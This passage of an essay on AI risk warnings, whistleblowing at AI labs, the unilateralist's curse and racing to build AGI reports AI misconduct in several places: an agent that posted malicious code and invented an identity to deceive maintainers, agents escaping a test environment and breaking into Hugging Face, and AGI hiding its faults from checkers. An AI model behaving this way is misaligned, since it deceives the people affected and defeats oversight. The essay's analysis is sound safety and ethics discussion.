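| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None given | None given | Ban superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | "A real risk" | None given | Develop the means to slow AI research |
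| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10%; about 50% at full speed | One year; three years | Stop improving training algorithms until security is better |

Joint statements are vague because hundreds of people have to agree on every word, but they help reduce pluralistic ignorance by showing that concern is respectable. One person can be precise, but listeners have to judge that person's reliability. A foreseer who wants both benefits could sign a broad statement and publish a separate forecast.

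Christiano's warning did several things well. He gave evidence that others could discuss, including a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Field, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then created a false identity to persuade the software's maintainers that the code was acceptable. Christiano also made a specific request to people who could act on it. Constantin reports that he wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because thieves could steal the results and a hostile country could then race ahead. He thought fixing security would take at least months, and he admitted that few people share his view.

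He had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. His board seat suggests that he is well informed, and it means that he was asking his own organisation to accept a large sacrifice. Field describes him only as formerly of OpenAI, so readers of that article could not take the board seat into account.

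The warning lost some of its precision on the way to the public. Wells wrote in his subtitle that, according to a top researcher, AI will "probably kill most of us", which the figures from the first evening do not imply. Christiano gave a takeover even odds only at full speed, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die if it happened. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half. Warners can't control headlines, but they can word their most frightening sentence with special care, because journalists will probably pick that one.

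The coming year will also provide little evidence about whether the forecast was right. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk for that year is 10% or 1%. After a year without a takeover, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. That would give Christiano little reason to retract the forecast and sceptics little reason to feel vindicated. Constantin also reports that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. A year without superintelligence would be somewhat better evidence, but still far from decisive. A warning about an event that should happen at most once therefore needs to include several smaller predictions, so that people can check the warner's judgement along the way.

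The effects of these warnings on opinion are easier to measure in experiments than in history. In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, although reading a headline once is not much like following years of news coverage.

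The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and was still about half in 2025. The extinction statement appeared during that rise, but so did ChatGPT's first boom and much other news. The later superintelligence statement did not produce a similar jump.

It is just as hard to tell how much warnings have changed policy. Days after the extinction statement, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, and at the time of the summit it launched the institute that later tested Claude. But the government had promised £100 million for a predecessor of the institute in April, a month before the statement, so the signatories may have encouraged a plan that already existed. So far, public warnings seem to have done more to get governments to study AI than to get anyone to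 stop building it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the leading companies did not pause.

### Signs of a warning done badly

A warning can be badly made even if it comes true. If the warner gives neither a date nor a probability, nobody can find out that the warning was wrong. If the date keeps moving without explanation, listeners have good reason to stop paying attention. Sounding equally sure about whether AI will transform society, when it will happen and who will die is also a bad sign. A quick check is to ask for the best opposing argument, which someone who has looked into the question properly should be able to give.

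Some warners also frighten schoolchildren about a choice that only ministers and executives can make, or include technical details that ordinary listeners don't need and that would help an attacker. Some don't disclose a job, shareholding or book that gives them an interest in being believed. Others treat every doubter as a fool or a coward, which makes it more embarrassing for doubters to change their minds later.

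Many bad warnings also leave people more frightened but no better able to act. If the pharmacist's sister lies awake for a week and then signs the same loan agreement because nobody told her what her other options were, the pharmacist's warning was correct but didn't help her.

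## What insiders owe when their knowledge is confidential

The pharmacist can show her sister everything behind her forecast, but the engineer has promised his employer he will keep some of his evidence secret.

### How much insiders know first

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies usually announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after first achieving it.

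Bad news can take months to come out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the letter, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

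Insiders can also miss warning signs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Constantin reports that the company has since replayed the events through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

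The engineer's advantage is therefore mostly that he learns about the systems he works on months before outsiders do. His account of what a new model did last week is much more reliable than his forecast of how AI will affect society by 2040.

### The promise, the secrets and the public

A promise creates a special obligation in the strict sense, but it binds only the people who made it. Suppose Ben makes Anna promise not to mention that his car's brakes are failing. If a friend asks to borrow the car, Anna must still warn the friend, who never agreed to the secrecy. Likewise, the engineer's contract can't cancel what he owes to people his company endangers.

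The engineer still has some reason to keep his promise of confidentiality. People record bad test results more frankly when they trust their colleagues to keep the results private, and managers who expect every worrying result to leak may order fewer tests. He also accepted a salary on the condition that he keep the promise. He needs a better reason to break it than a feeling that the public would be interested.

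Security is often a stronger reason for silence. A thief who learned how the company trains its models could build a similar system without the safeguards. But the engineer can usually describe a danger without revealing the training method. If he reports that agents escaped and that nobody noticed for days, a thief learns very little about how to build the system.

Disclosure is hard when the danger lies in the design itself, because nobody can fully explain the danger without describing the design. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported concerns that a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made it harder to monitor. An insider with such a worry should look for a regulator or an authorised evaluator who can keep the secret, and approach the press only if that fails.

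### Conditions for blowing the whistle

In 1981, writing about Ford engineers who knew that the Pinto's fuel tank was unsafe, the business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for going public that ethicists still discuss. He argued that employees may go public if the product threatens serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every other channel inside the company. They have a duty to do so only if they also have evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will prevent the harm. Each condition is harder to apply when the harm is only a prediction.

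A harm need not be certain to count as serious, since a one-in-ten chance of many deaths is serious by any ordinary standard. But the engineer has to say who would suffer and how.

Using internal channels takes time, so the case for requiring an engineer to try every one is weaker when the danger is closer. Suppose he goes to his manager, then to a safety committee, then to the board, and each takes two months to answer. If the chance of disaster is 2% a month, the chance that it comes before he has finished is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. At 0.1% a month, it is only 0.6%.

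Internal channels are also of little use when executives already know about the danger and have decided to carry on. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he declared that the people who build AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Internal channels can be more useful for reporting a specific fault, which managers may not know about and may be glad to fix.

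*Good evidence.* The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in the cold. They could support their warning with damaged seals from earlier flights. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. An escaped agent is somewhat like a damaged seal, because it is a recorded failure that others can examine. The engineer has no such record of the AI takeover he thinks it leads to, so it seems fair to ask only for evidence that would persuade an impartial observer to investigate. He should also keep the documented facts separate from his forecast, so that people who doubt the forecast don't dismiss the facts too.

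*A reasonable chance of helping.* Coxon got attention quickly. Within days, American lawmakers were calling for new rules (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, Reuters, 2026). A month later, he was due to testify to New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But calling for rules is much easier than passing them, and few employees could expect as much attention as he got.

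The philosopher Michael Davis thinks this last condition asks too much, since whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they reveal. On his view, people must speak out because their own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. That fits the engineer, who helps build the models, better than a company accountant. But Davis's theory requires a wrong that is already under way, so the engineer would have to argue that building something this risky is itself wrong, even if it never hurts anyone.

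### Should anyone build AGI in secret?

Kokotajlo argues that the secrecy itself is wrong. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, a higher standard than most definitions set. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first company to build AGI will probably hide it for months while using it to automate research, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown.
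2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the system is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
3. Some faults in such a system would lead it to hide them. A small group in a hurry will probably miss at least one, and one could be enough for a catastrophe.
4. Even if the system has no such fault, the group that controls it will have unprecedented power over everyone else.
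5. Training AGI in secret is therefore both unsafe and unethical.

Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved because a company that kept its secret from the president would risk being shut down if an employee talked. A president who already knew would be more likely to regard that employee as a traitor. If this is right, officials may be least willing to listen to the engineer when he has the most to tell them.

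Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would intensify the race and that it was safest for responsible people to reach AGI first. By 2025 he believed that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. He also expected China to find out about the work despite any secrecy, much as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

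He proposes limited disclosure. Companies would keep the models' weights, the numbers that make them work, away from terrorists. Once a model passed certain tests, they would publish the best scores of their internal systems, along with a "safety case" explaining why they think they are not endangering the public. They would let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models under close monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He is less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them.

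The best case for secrecy starts with what rivals can learn from an announcement. A company that announces AGI shows every competitor that it can be built, and its published scores hint at which methods worked. Szilard's experience with graphite suggests that withholding a single result can sometimes lead a competitor to choose a slower method. A company that has told nobody may also find it easier to stop and check its work, since no investor or general is waiting for the next version. And a government that hears the news may seize the project and run it less carefully.

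One reader of the essay makes a different objection, that publicity would not spread power because either the developers or the president would end up deciding what the system should value. The reader adds that no one has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all of humanity, and the difficulties that Condorcet and later theorists found in collective decisions support this. But the objection concerns only the fourth step. Even if outsiders never get a say in what AGI is for, they can still find faults that a few dozen tired insiders have missed.

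Events since then mostly support Kokotajlo's view. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from an outsider. According to the House Democrats' letter, by late October 2026, after months of bad publicity, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models. The pause counts slightly against his belief that companies race as hard as they can regardless, but it also suggests that public exposure can slow a company down, which supports his conclusion. The case for secrecy remains strong for training methods and weights, but it is weak for test results, accidents and the reasons for thinking a model safe.

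### What the law protects

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it in May.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies for four things:

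- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- freedom to raise concerns publicly, so long as employees protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed

Legislators have since protected some disclosures. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a breach of the act. It also protects them if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from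 a single incident. Someone who predicts that AI will put translators out of work is therefore not covered. The engineer may not be covered either, because this part of the law applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It applies to past breaches and to ones that are very likely to happen, and it protects people who go public as a last resort, for instance when the authorities have failed to act. A forecast can qualify only if it is about a company breaking the rules. The AI Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only inside a San Francisco office.

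In 2025, senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. It would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or their own managers. More than twenty public interest groups backed the bill within a month, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before new members arrive in January 2027.

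In their analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill is mostly good but might not protect evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, or employees who report breaches of state law. The second gap would matter in California, where the federal bill might not protect an employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

| Law | Status | Does it cover a forecast of danger? |
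|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only of a specific, substantial danger of catastrophe |
| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Only of a likely breach of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed; in committee in mid-2026 | Only of a specific, substantial danger that the company is failing to deal with |

None of these laws would protect the engineer for announcing that transformative AI will arrive in 2028. That seems right where secrets are involved, since a law that let employees publish confidential evidence for any sincere forecast would also protect mistaken ones. He can usually state the forecast without the secrets, as Coxon did. The bigger gap is the lack of protection for telling outsiders. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, explains that existing law protects California whistleblowers who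 go to the government or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private organisations. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. But groups like METR often understand the evidence better than a government office does, so a good compromise would be to let regulators approve a few of them to receive it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

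Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. According to press reports, it had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety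 organisation.

The three give a different account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They deny leaking anything to The Information or dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. Korbak was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he says it was his job to do. He maintains that the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he was working on it. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over keeping models easy to monitor, and claims to have had senior support and to have removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

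Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the messages or named the rules that the three broke. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its designs. But if the rules really were changing from week to week, careful employees could have broken them without knowing. It is also possible that the three shared too much and that OpenAI welcomed a reason to dismiss them.

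Whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage others from speaking. People who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything that looks similar, including conversations the company wants them to have. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. This would take the company little effort and make it easier to discipline people who do leak secrets.

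### Who should pay for speaking

An employee who reports a danger may lose a salary, shares and a career, and the people who benefit usually bear none of that loss.

Rewards for whistleblowers do not solve this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A correct warning that prevents a disaster may lead to no fine, so there would be no money to share with the person who gave it.

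Insurance would suit predicted harms better. Suppose that each year one employee in 200 loses $600,000 by raising a safety concern. A fund could cover these losses for $3,000 per employee a year, which AI companies could easily afford. It is reasonable for them to pay, since they create the risk and choose what to keep secret. An independent panel would decide who qualified. It should consider whether the employee had good evidence and chose a sensible audience, but not whether the disaster happened, because a warning about a 10% risk can be reasonable even though the disaster usually won't happen. The panel should also deny claims from people who published secrets they could have left out of their warnings.

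No such fund exists, so the engineer has to decide under the present rules. If he has seen a specific and serious danger, he should report it inside the company. If nothing changes, he should get his own legal advice and then report it to the attorney general or another authority the law recognises. That route reveals little to thieves and gives him the most protection available. Only a grave and urgent danger would justify disclosing confidential evidence more widely. If he has only a forecast, he can publish it without the secrets, or resign and explain why, though he should expect either to have consequences for him.

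## Going beyond warning: acting alone, preparing and making agreements

People who hear a warning are free to ignore it. If the engineer has told his managers and the attorney general about a danger and neither has done anything, he may consider acting alone. He could sabotage a training run, publish a dangerous model for everyone to study, or found a company he trusts to build AI more carefully. Any of these would affect millions of people who had no say in the decision.

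### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five engineers could each sabotage a training run, and that sabotage would in fact do more harm than good. All five mean well, but the question is hard, so each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that sabotage would help. Each of them will probably get it right. The chance that all five do is only about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

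1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

With twenty engineers, it would be about 99%.

When several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because the person who most overestimates the item's value tends to win. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits on his Australian estate in 1859 because he expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits eventually ruined large areas of farmland.

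Independent mistakes are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. If the five engineers had all relied on the same report, the chance of sabotage would be closer to 20%.

The simplest remedy is for them to talk, since the most optimistic one may then discover his mistake. But someone planning sabotage can hardly ask his colleagues what they think of the plan, and people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

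Someone who can't consult the others can still take their likely judgments into account. A sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because winning would mean everyone else valued it less. Similarly, the engineer can ask what he would think of sabotage if he knew that four equally thoughtful colleagues had considered and rejected it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who alone can act should go ahead with the best-looking half of possible acts. If two people can act, each should go ahead with only about the best-looking 35%, and if four can, with only the best-looking 24%.

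Finally, people can go along with the group while still disagreeing with it. They can obey existing laws, hold a vote among everyone able to act, or do what they think such a vote would decide. American microbiologists took this approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. A conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines.

Deferring to a group can also block acts that would do good. Suppose each engineer has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act, as well as a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one:

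| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 67% | 0.03% |
| One chosen person decides | 20% | 20% |
| A majority of the five decides | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, which affects treaties that every signatory must ratify. A majority vote does well at both allowing good acts and preventing harmful ones. If good and harmful acts are equally common, it is better than letting anyone act alone unless missing a good act is more than about eleven times as bad as allowing a harmful one. Someone who thinks he is preventing human extinction will believe that missing a good act is that much worse, but he may be wrong about this as well as about whether his act is good.

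Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among those officials would have kept them secret. One answer is that the vote should also include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. Another is that people remember the rebels who were right better than those who were wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

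The objection is strong when the people who would vote have a reason to keep quiet, as Ellsberg's colleagues did and the engineer's colleagues may. It therefore supports whistleblowing more than sabotage. The public would probably vote to be told that agents had escaped, but it is much less clear that they would vote to let an anonymous employee decide which models get trained. Before doing anything drastic, the engineer should ask why none of the colleagues who could have done it already has, and he should probably keep thinking if the only explanation he finds is cowardice.

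### Building it first, and more safely

Founding AI companies is probably the most consequential thing early foreseers have done. The founders' reasons are better than critics sometimes admit. They expect somebody to build transformative AI soon, whatever cautious people do, and they think the world will be safer if some of the builders are cautious. They also think a company has far more influence over its rivals and the law if it is among the leaders.

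Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better when the company is a leader in the field. He cites decisions that lost Anthropic money or goodwill as evidence of good faith, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that its sacrifices were substantial.

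But the founders of each company judge this argument for themselves, so the people who act on it will tend to be those who most overrate their own ability to make AI safe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its leaders with such a powerful technology, much as OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google. Each group expected to be more responsible than the one before, and the result was three leading companies instead of one.

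The curse applies most directly to whoever starts the race. Once somebody has started, staying out no longer prevents the danger, and a careful latecomer faces the different question of whether one more competitor makes disaster less likely. Suppose that the existing companies would each bring a 20% risk of disaster if they built transformative AI first, and that a careful newcomer would bring a 10% risk. If the newcomer has one chance in three of being first, the overall risk falls from 20% to:

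(1/3) × 10% + (2/3) × 20% ≈ 16.7%

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If this adds more than 3.3 percentage points to every company's risk, the newcomer makes the world more dangerous. If its good example also lowers its rivals' risk to 17%, as Amodei would hope, that threshold rises to 5.3 points. Nobody has real figures to replace these illustrative ones, which is a problem for an argument that depends on them.

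### Asking the passengers

Even if the newcomer lowers the overall risk, it still risks other people's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

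Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. A useful product is worth much more than five minutes, but Altman was risking billions of lives instead of four, and nobody could tell him the probability of disaster. Unlike the driver, he also hadn't asked the people he was putting at risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence that the release was acceptable, because 99 out of 100 jumps over the bridge would also succeed.

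The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th release.

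Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He doubts that individual informed consent, which doctors need from patients, can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead.

A company might reply that several taxis are racing towards the bridge with the same passengers in all of them, so one driver who brakes saves nobody. This is a good reply to a demand that one company stop alone, but a poor excuse for not asking the public, because a company can campaign for a public decision without first falling behind. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, September 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei both thought AI development needed to slow down. If company leaders want to slow down, they have even more reason to support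 a law that makes every company do so together.

### Rules for people who join a race

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he asks what rules would have served a well-meaning physicist on the Manhattan Project and would now serve someone at an AI company. He wants rules that still work if the person following them is misinformed or biased.

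In his account, people are racing when they think it is better that they win than that a rival does, and for that reason do something that would otherwise be wrong. Anyone in that position should write down in advance when they would stop. They should keep checking how close the rival is, and weigh the harm of the rival winning against the dangers of the race. They should also seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation, even if these seem likely to fail.

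Before making any decision that might cause a disaster, they should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get, including from people with no money or power at stake. They also need overwhelming evidence of benefit, which independent reviewers should check. Because the calculation could easily be wrong, Saunders thinks that benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify such a decision, though benefits ten times as large might. Nobody should give power to unaccountable people or structures. If people notice that they can't keep to these principles, he thinks the safest course is usually to leave.

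The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows why the stopping rule matters. He realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, but left when it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Most of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed.

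According to Saunders, OpenAI's first draft of its rules for dangerous models did not cover whether the company would release a model in the most dangerous category, and a senior executive suggested that it might want to. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the danger. He gives the company credit for that, but the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders also saw little serious effort to find an alternative to racing, and he eventually resigned.

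A rival with fewer scruples could take advantage of someone who followed all eight principles, but most of the principles take little time to follow. Writing down a stopping condition does not slow a company until the condition is met, and people who can't think of one should wonder whether they are still racing because of the rival.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic used to have a stopping condition of this kind, a commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

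This was among the complaints behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), the latter of whom runs the Center, report in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than a thousand people had signed within a week.

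A spokesperson told Nolan later that month that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The spokesperson restated the strategy without answering the charges. Amodei had already gone further in his October reply, conceding that the company could have handled several matters better, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. But he stood by its overall record.

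The signatories include Nobel laureates and some of the best-known people in AI safety, but also "accelerationists", who want AI as soon as possible. People who think Anthropic is moving too fast can sign the same sentence as people who dislike its support for regulation. Their agreement resembles spurious unanimity and gives little guidance about what Anthropic should do instead.

The complaint about pausing is the most serious under Saunders's principles. Anthropic can fairly answer that stopping alone might only hand the lead to less careful companies. But if that is always true, its strategy never requires it to stop, however dangerous its models become. Outsiders then can't tell a careful company that reluctantly stays in the race from a careless one that gives the same explanation. Anthropic would do better to promise to pause under conditions that depend on rivals, such as two other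 leading companies pausing, and to let an outside body check whether those conditions are met.

### Protecting the future without designing it

Some people in AI safety think a small group may have to do something even more drastic than building AI first. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute and a signatory of the statement about Anthropic, defends this view in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't expect one. He therefore thinks whoever is in the right place will have to carry out a "pivotal act", an intervention that stops anyone from destroying the world with AI.

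Soares also thinks such a group must not decide how the future should go. If the Romans had permanently fixed their moral opinions, we would still live by them, and he sees no reason to trust ours much more. The group should remove the immediate danger and then hand all lasting decisions to a process that lets people learn and change their minds.

This important limit applies to companies and governments as well as to individuals acting alone. It also means that seeing the danger first doesn't earn foreseers a larger say in the values of the future. But Soares gives only weak reasons to expect the group to respect this limit. He argues that serious alignment researchers already take fairness and moral humility for granted, and that anyone competent enough to make AI safe would probably be wise enough to give up power. Szilard and Einstein also had good intentions at first, but by 1945 other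 people were making the decisions. Saunders would ask who could make the group hand over power if it changed its mind.

Protecting the future is also hard to separate from shaping it. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a group would have to overrule governments and decide which projects count as dangerous. The person most convinced that the world needs a pivotal act may be the most mistaken of those able to carry one out.

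One reader replied that Soares gives up on international agreement too early. The ideas behind nuclear deterrence date from around 1960 and led to a treaty by 1972. The ban on biological weapons took four years from proposal to signature, and New START took about two. Another commenter defended Soares, answering that only one to five years might pass between the first AI that matches top scientists and the point when people can no longer compete with AI. On those figures, an agreement is possible, but only if people start working on it before the danger is obvious.

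### Preparing before progress speeds up

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought make the broader case for early preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself so fast that progress becomes much faster than usual. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

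"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would shrink to about eight months. President Kennedy would have had 31 hours to deal with the Cuban missile crisis instead of thirteen days. Parliaments and courts would not speed up, so a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of change.

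MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to lead to a rapid series of decisions that will be hard to reverse. Some concern new weapons, or groups that could use AI to seize power. Others concern who owns resources in space, and what people owe to digital minds if some of them can suffer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave such problems to the superintelligent AI expected soon if the problems arise late, when people will have better advice than they do now. They think this approach fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, when the opportunity to act closes early, or when a solution takes years to set up. For example, a superintelligence's advice on preventing a coup would come too late if the coup had already put someone else in charge of the superintelligence.

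They therefore want several things to begin before progress speeds up:

- safeguards against anyone using AI to take power, including checks that AI systems have no hidden loyalty to a particular person or company
- AI tools that help people to forecast, check facts and negotiate, so that officials already know how to use them when decisions start to pile up
- early work on the law of outer space and the treatment of digital minds, before somebody's first move becomes the rule
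- better understanding of AI among the people who will have to make these decisions

Some of these preparations depend on the forecast more than others. Better fact-checking and well-informed officials would be useful even if AI advanced slowly, so foreseers can reasonably ask sceptics to help pay for them. A detailed law on the ownership of distant stars would be worth much less if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, and it might rest on assumptions that later look foolish. A few people drafting proposals on such subjects are probably enough for now.

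Preparing with others also avoids most of the unilateralist's curse, because nothing happens until other people agree to it. It suits the pharmacist better than heroic acts would. She could ask her professional association to work out who is responsible when an AI checks prescriptions, and what happens to trainees if it takes over their work. Her colleagues don't have to share her forecast to think those questions are worth discussing.

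### Agreeing while nobody knows who will win

Another reason some agreements have to come early is that they only work while the parties are uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them with insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards it is too late to make one.

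The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose both expect AI to give one of them a decisive advantage, and think each is equally likely to win. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Alternatively, they can agree now to take 5,000 each.

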